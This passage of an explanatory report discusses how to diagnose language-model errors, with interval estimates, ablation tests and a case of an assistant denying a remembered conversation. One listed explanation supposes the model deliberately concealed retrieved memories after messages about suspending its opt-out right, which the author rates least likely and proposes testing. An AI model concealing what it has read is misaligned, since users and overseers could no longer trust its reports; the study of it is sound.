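For 80 of 200, the interval runs from about 33% to 47%. The formula treats the claims as independent. If several came from the same report, they would tend to fail together and the true interval would be wider.

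Repeating an irrelevant passage of the same length corrected 20 claims, so about 10% would have been corrected by almost any change to the prompt. The evidence accounts for the remaining 30 percentage points or so. If all 20 of those claims are among the 80 corrected with the evidence, the 95% interval for the difference is about 24 to 36 points. If none are, it is about 21 to 39. The difference doesn't show which 60 corrections were due to the evidence, but running each claim several times under both conditions would help to identify them.

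The investigator then blanks out the company's founding year in the original prompts for the 80 corrected claims. In 50 cases, the model gives the same wrong number, which fits an attention failure. In the other 30, the answer changes, so the year already had some influence, and restating it may only have strengthened that influence.

For 40 claims in the knowledge test, the model did not give the rival's year under any wording, so it either lacks the fact or has it but could not be prompted to state it. For another 40, it gave the year under some wordings but not others, which suggests recall failure.

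The 120 claims for which the model could give both years are not all reasoning failures. They probably include most of the claims that restating corrected, since a model that can't give the rival's founding year can seldom get the difference right. A stricter test puts both years next to the question. The model still gets 30 differences wrong on this test, and these are the best candidates for reasoning failures.

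Without the irrelevant passage and the self-check, the shares in the table add up to 135%. This is partly because a claim can meet the conditions of several tests at once, as when the model knows both years and restating one of them corrects the claim. Some claims also have two faults. For example, if 10 of the 30 claims that stayed wrong with both years supplied are also among the 40 for which the model never gave the rival's year, those 10 count as both missing knowledge and reasoning failures.

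Two faults can also hide each other. If the model overlooked the company's year and didn't know the rival's, restating the company's year won't correct the claim, so the test will miss the attention failure.

The same overlap appears in Hu and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking. At least 419 of its 699 errors were on questions where it had passed both fact checks, and those same errors disappeared once the prompt included the scientists' profiles. A breakdown of errors by cause would therefore count them twice.

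For the self-check, the investigator adds 200 grounded claims about other companies in the same collection. If the model rejects 30 of these (15%) and 65% of the ungrounded claims, its AUROC is (1 + 0.65 − 0.15)/2 = 0.75. This score helps the investigator decide whether to add a self-check to the system, but it doesn't change the diagnosis of any claim.

### One denial in 88 calls

A single error can be much harder to explain than a set of errors. In August 2026, a forum author described a personal assistant that combined a language model with a database of past conversations. Before each reply, a program copied relevant passages from the database into the prompt. When the author told the assistant about completing a course, adding "I don't know if you knew", it replied that it had not known and had no memory of earlier conversations. But the stored prompt included a message from six days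 earlier in which the author had told it the same thing.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so its statement in this reply that it had no memory was correct in a narrow sense. But its claim to be learning about the course only now was ungrounded, because the prompt contradicted it.

The author searched 88 calls that contained retrieved memories and found one denial of this kind. The Wilson interval for the rate is about 0.2% to 6.2%. The search matched particular phrases and may have missed other denials, so the true rate could be higher.

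The author considers four explanations:

- The memories came at the end of a long prompt, and the model did not use them (an attention failure).
- The model read the memories but did not count inserted text as something it remembered.
- The denial was a stock phrase, which the author's "I don't know if you knew" invited.
- The model concealed what it had read. Earlier that day it had received messages, sent by mistake, announcing the suspension of its right to opt out.

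The author finds concealment the least supported explanation but cannot rule it out. About twenty hours later, during a scheduled run, the assistant mentioned its retrieved memories without being asked and recognised them as past conversations. This shows that the assistant could use the memories, but not whether it used them when it wrote the denial.

Replaying the stored prompt many times with controlled changes would be the best way to separate the explanations.

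| Change to the prompt | Explanation it supports if denials become rarer |
|---|---|
| Move the old message about the course next to the new one | Attention failure |
| Rename the memories as the assistant's own recollections | The model did not count them as memory |
| Delete "I don't know if you knew" | Stock phrase |
| Replace the earlier messages about opting out with neutral text of the same length | Concealment |

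The author had no design that could separate the effects of the memories' position and name. Testing every combination of the four changes (16 versions of the prompt) would solve this, because the investigator could measure the effect of each change while holding the others fixed. Even then, fewer denials after the last change would be weak evidence of concealment, because the earlier conversation also dealt with a false record in the assistant's memory, which might have made the model less likely to rely on its memories in general.

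The number of replays needed depends on how often this prompt leads to a denial, which could be far more often than once in 88 calls. If the rate is 50%, about 60 replays under each of two conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. If it is 1%, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 4,700 replays under each. The investigator should therefore first estimate the rate by replaying the unchanged prompt about 100 times. If the denial never recurs, perhaps because the provider has since updated the model, the cause may remain unknown.
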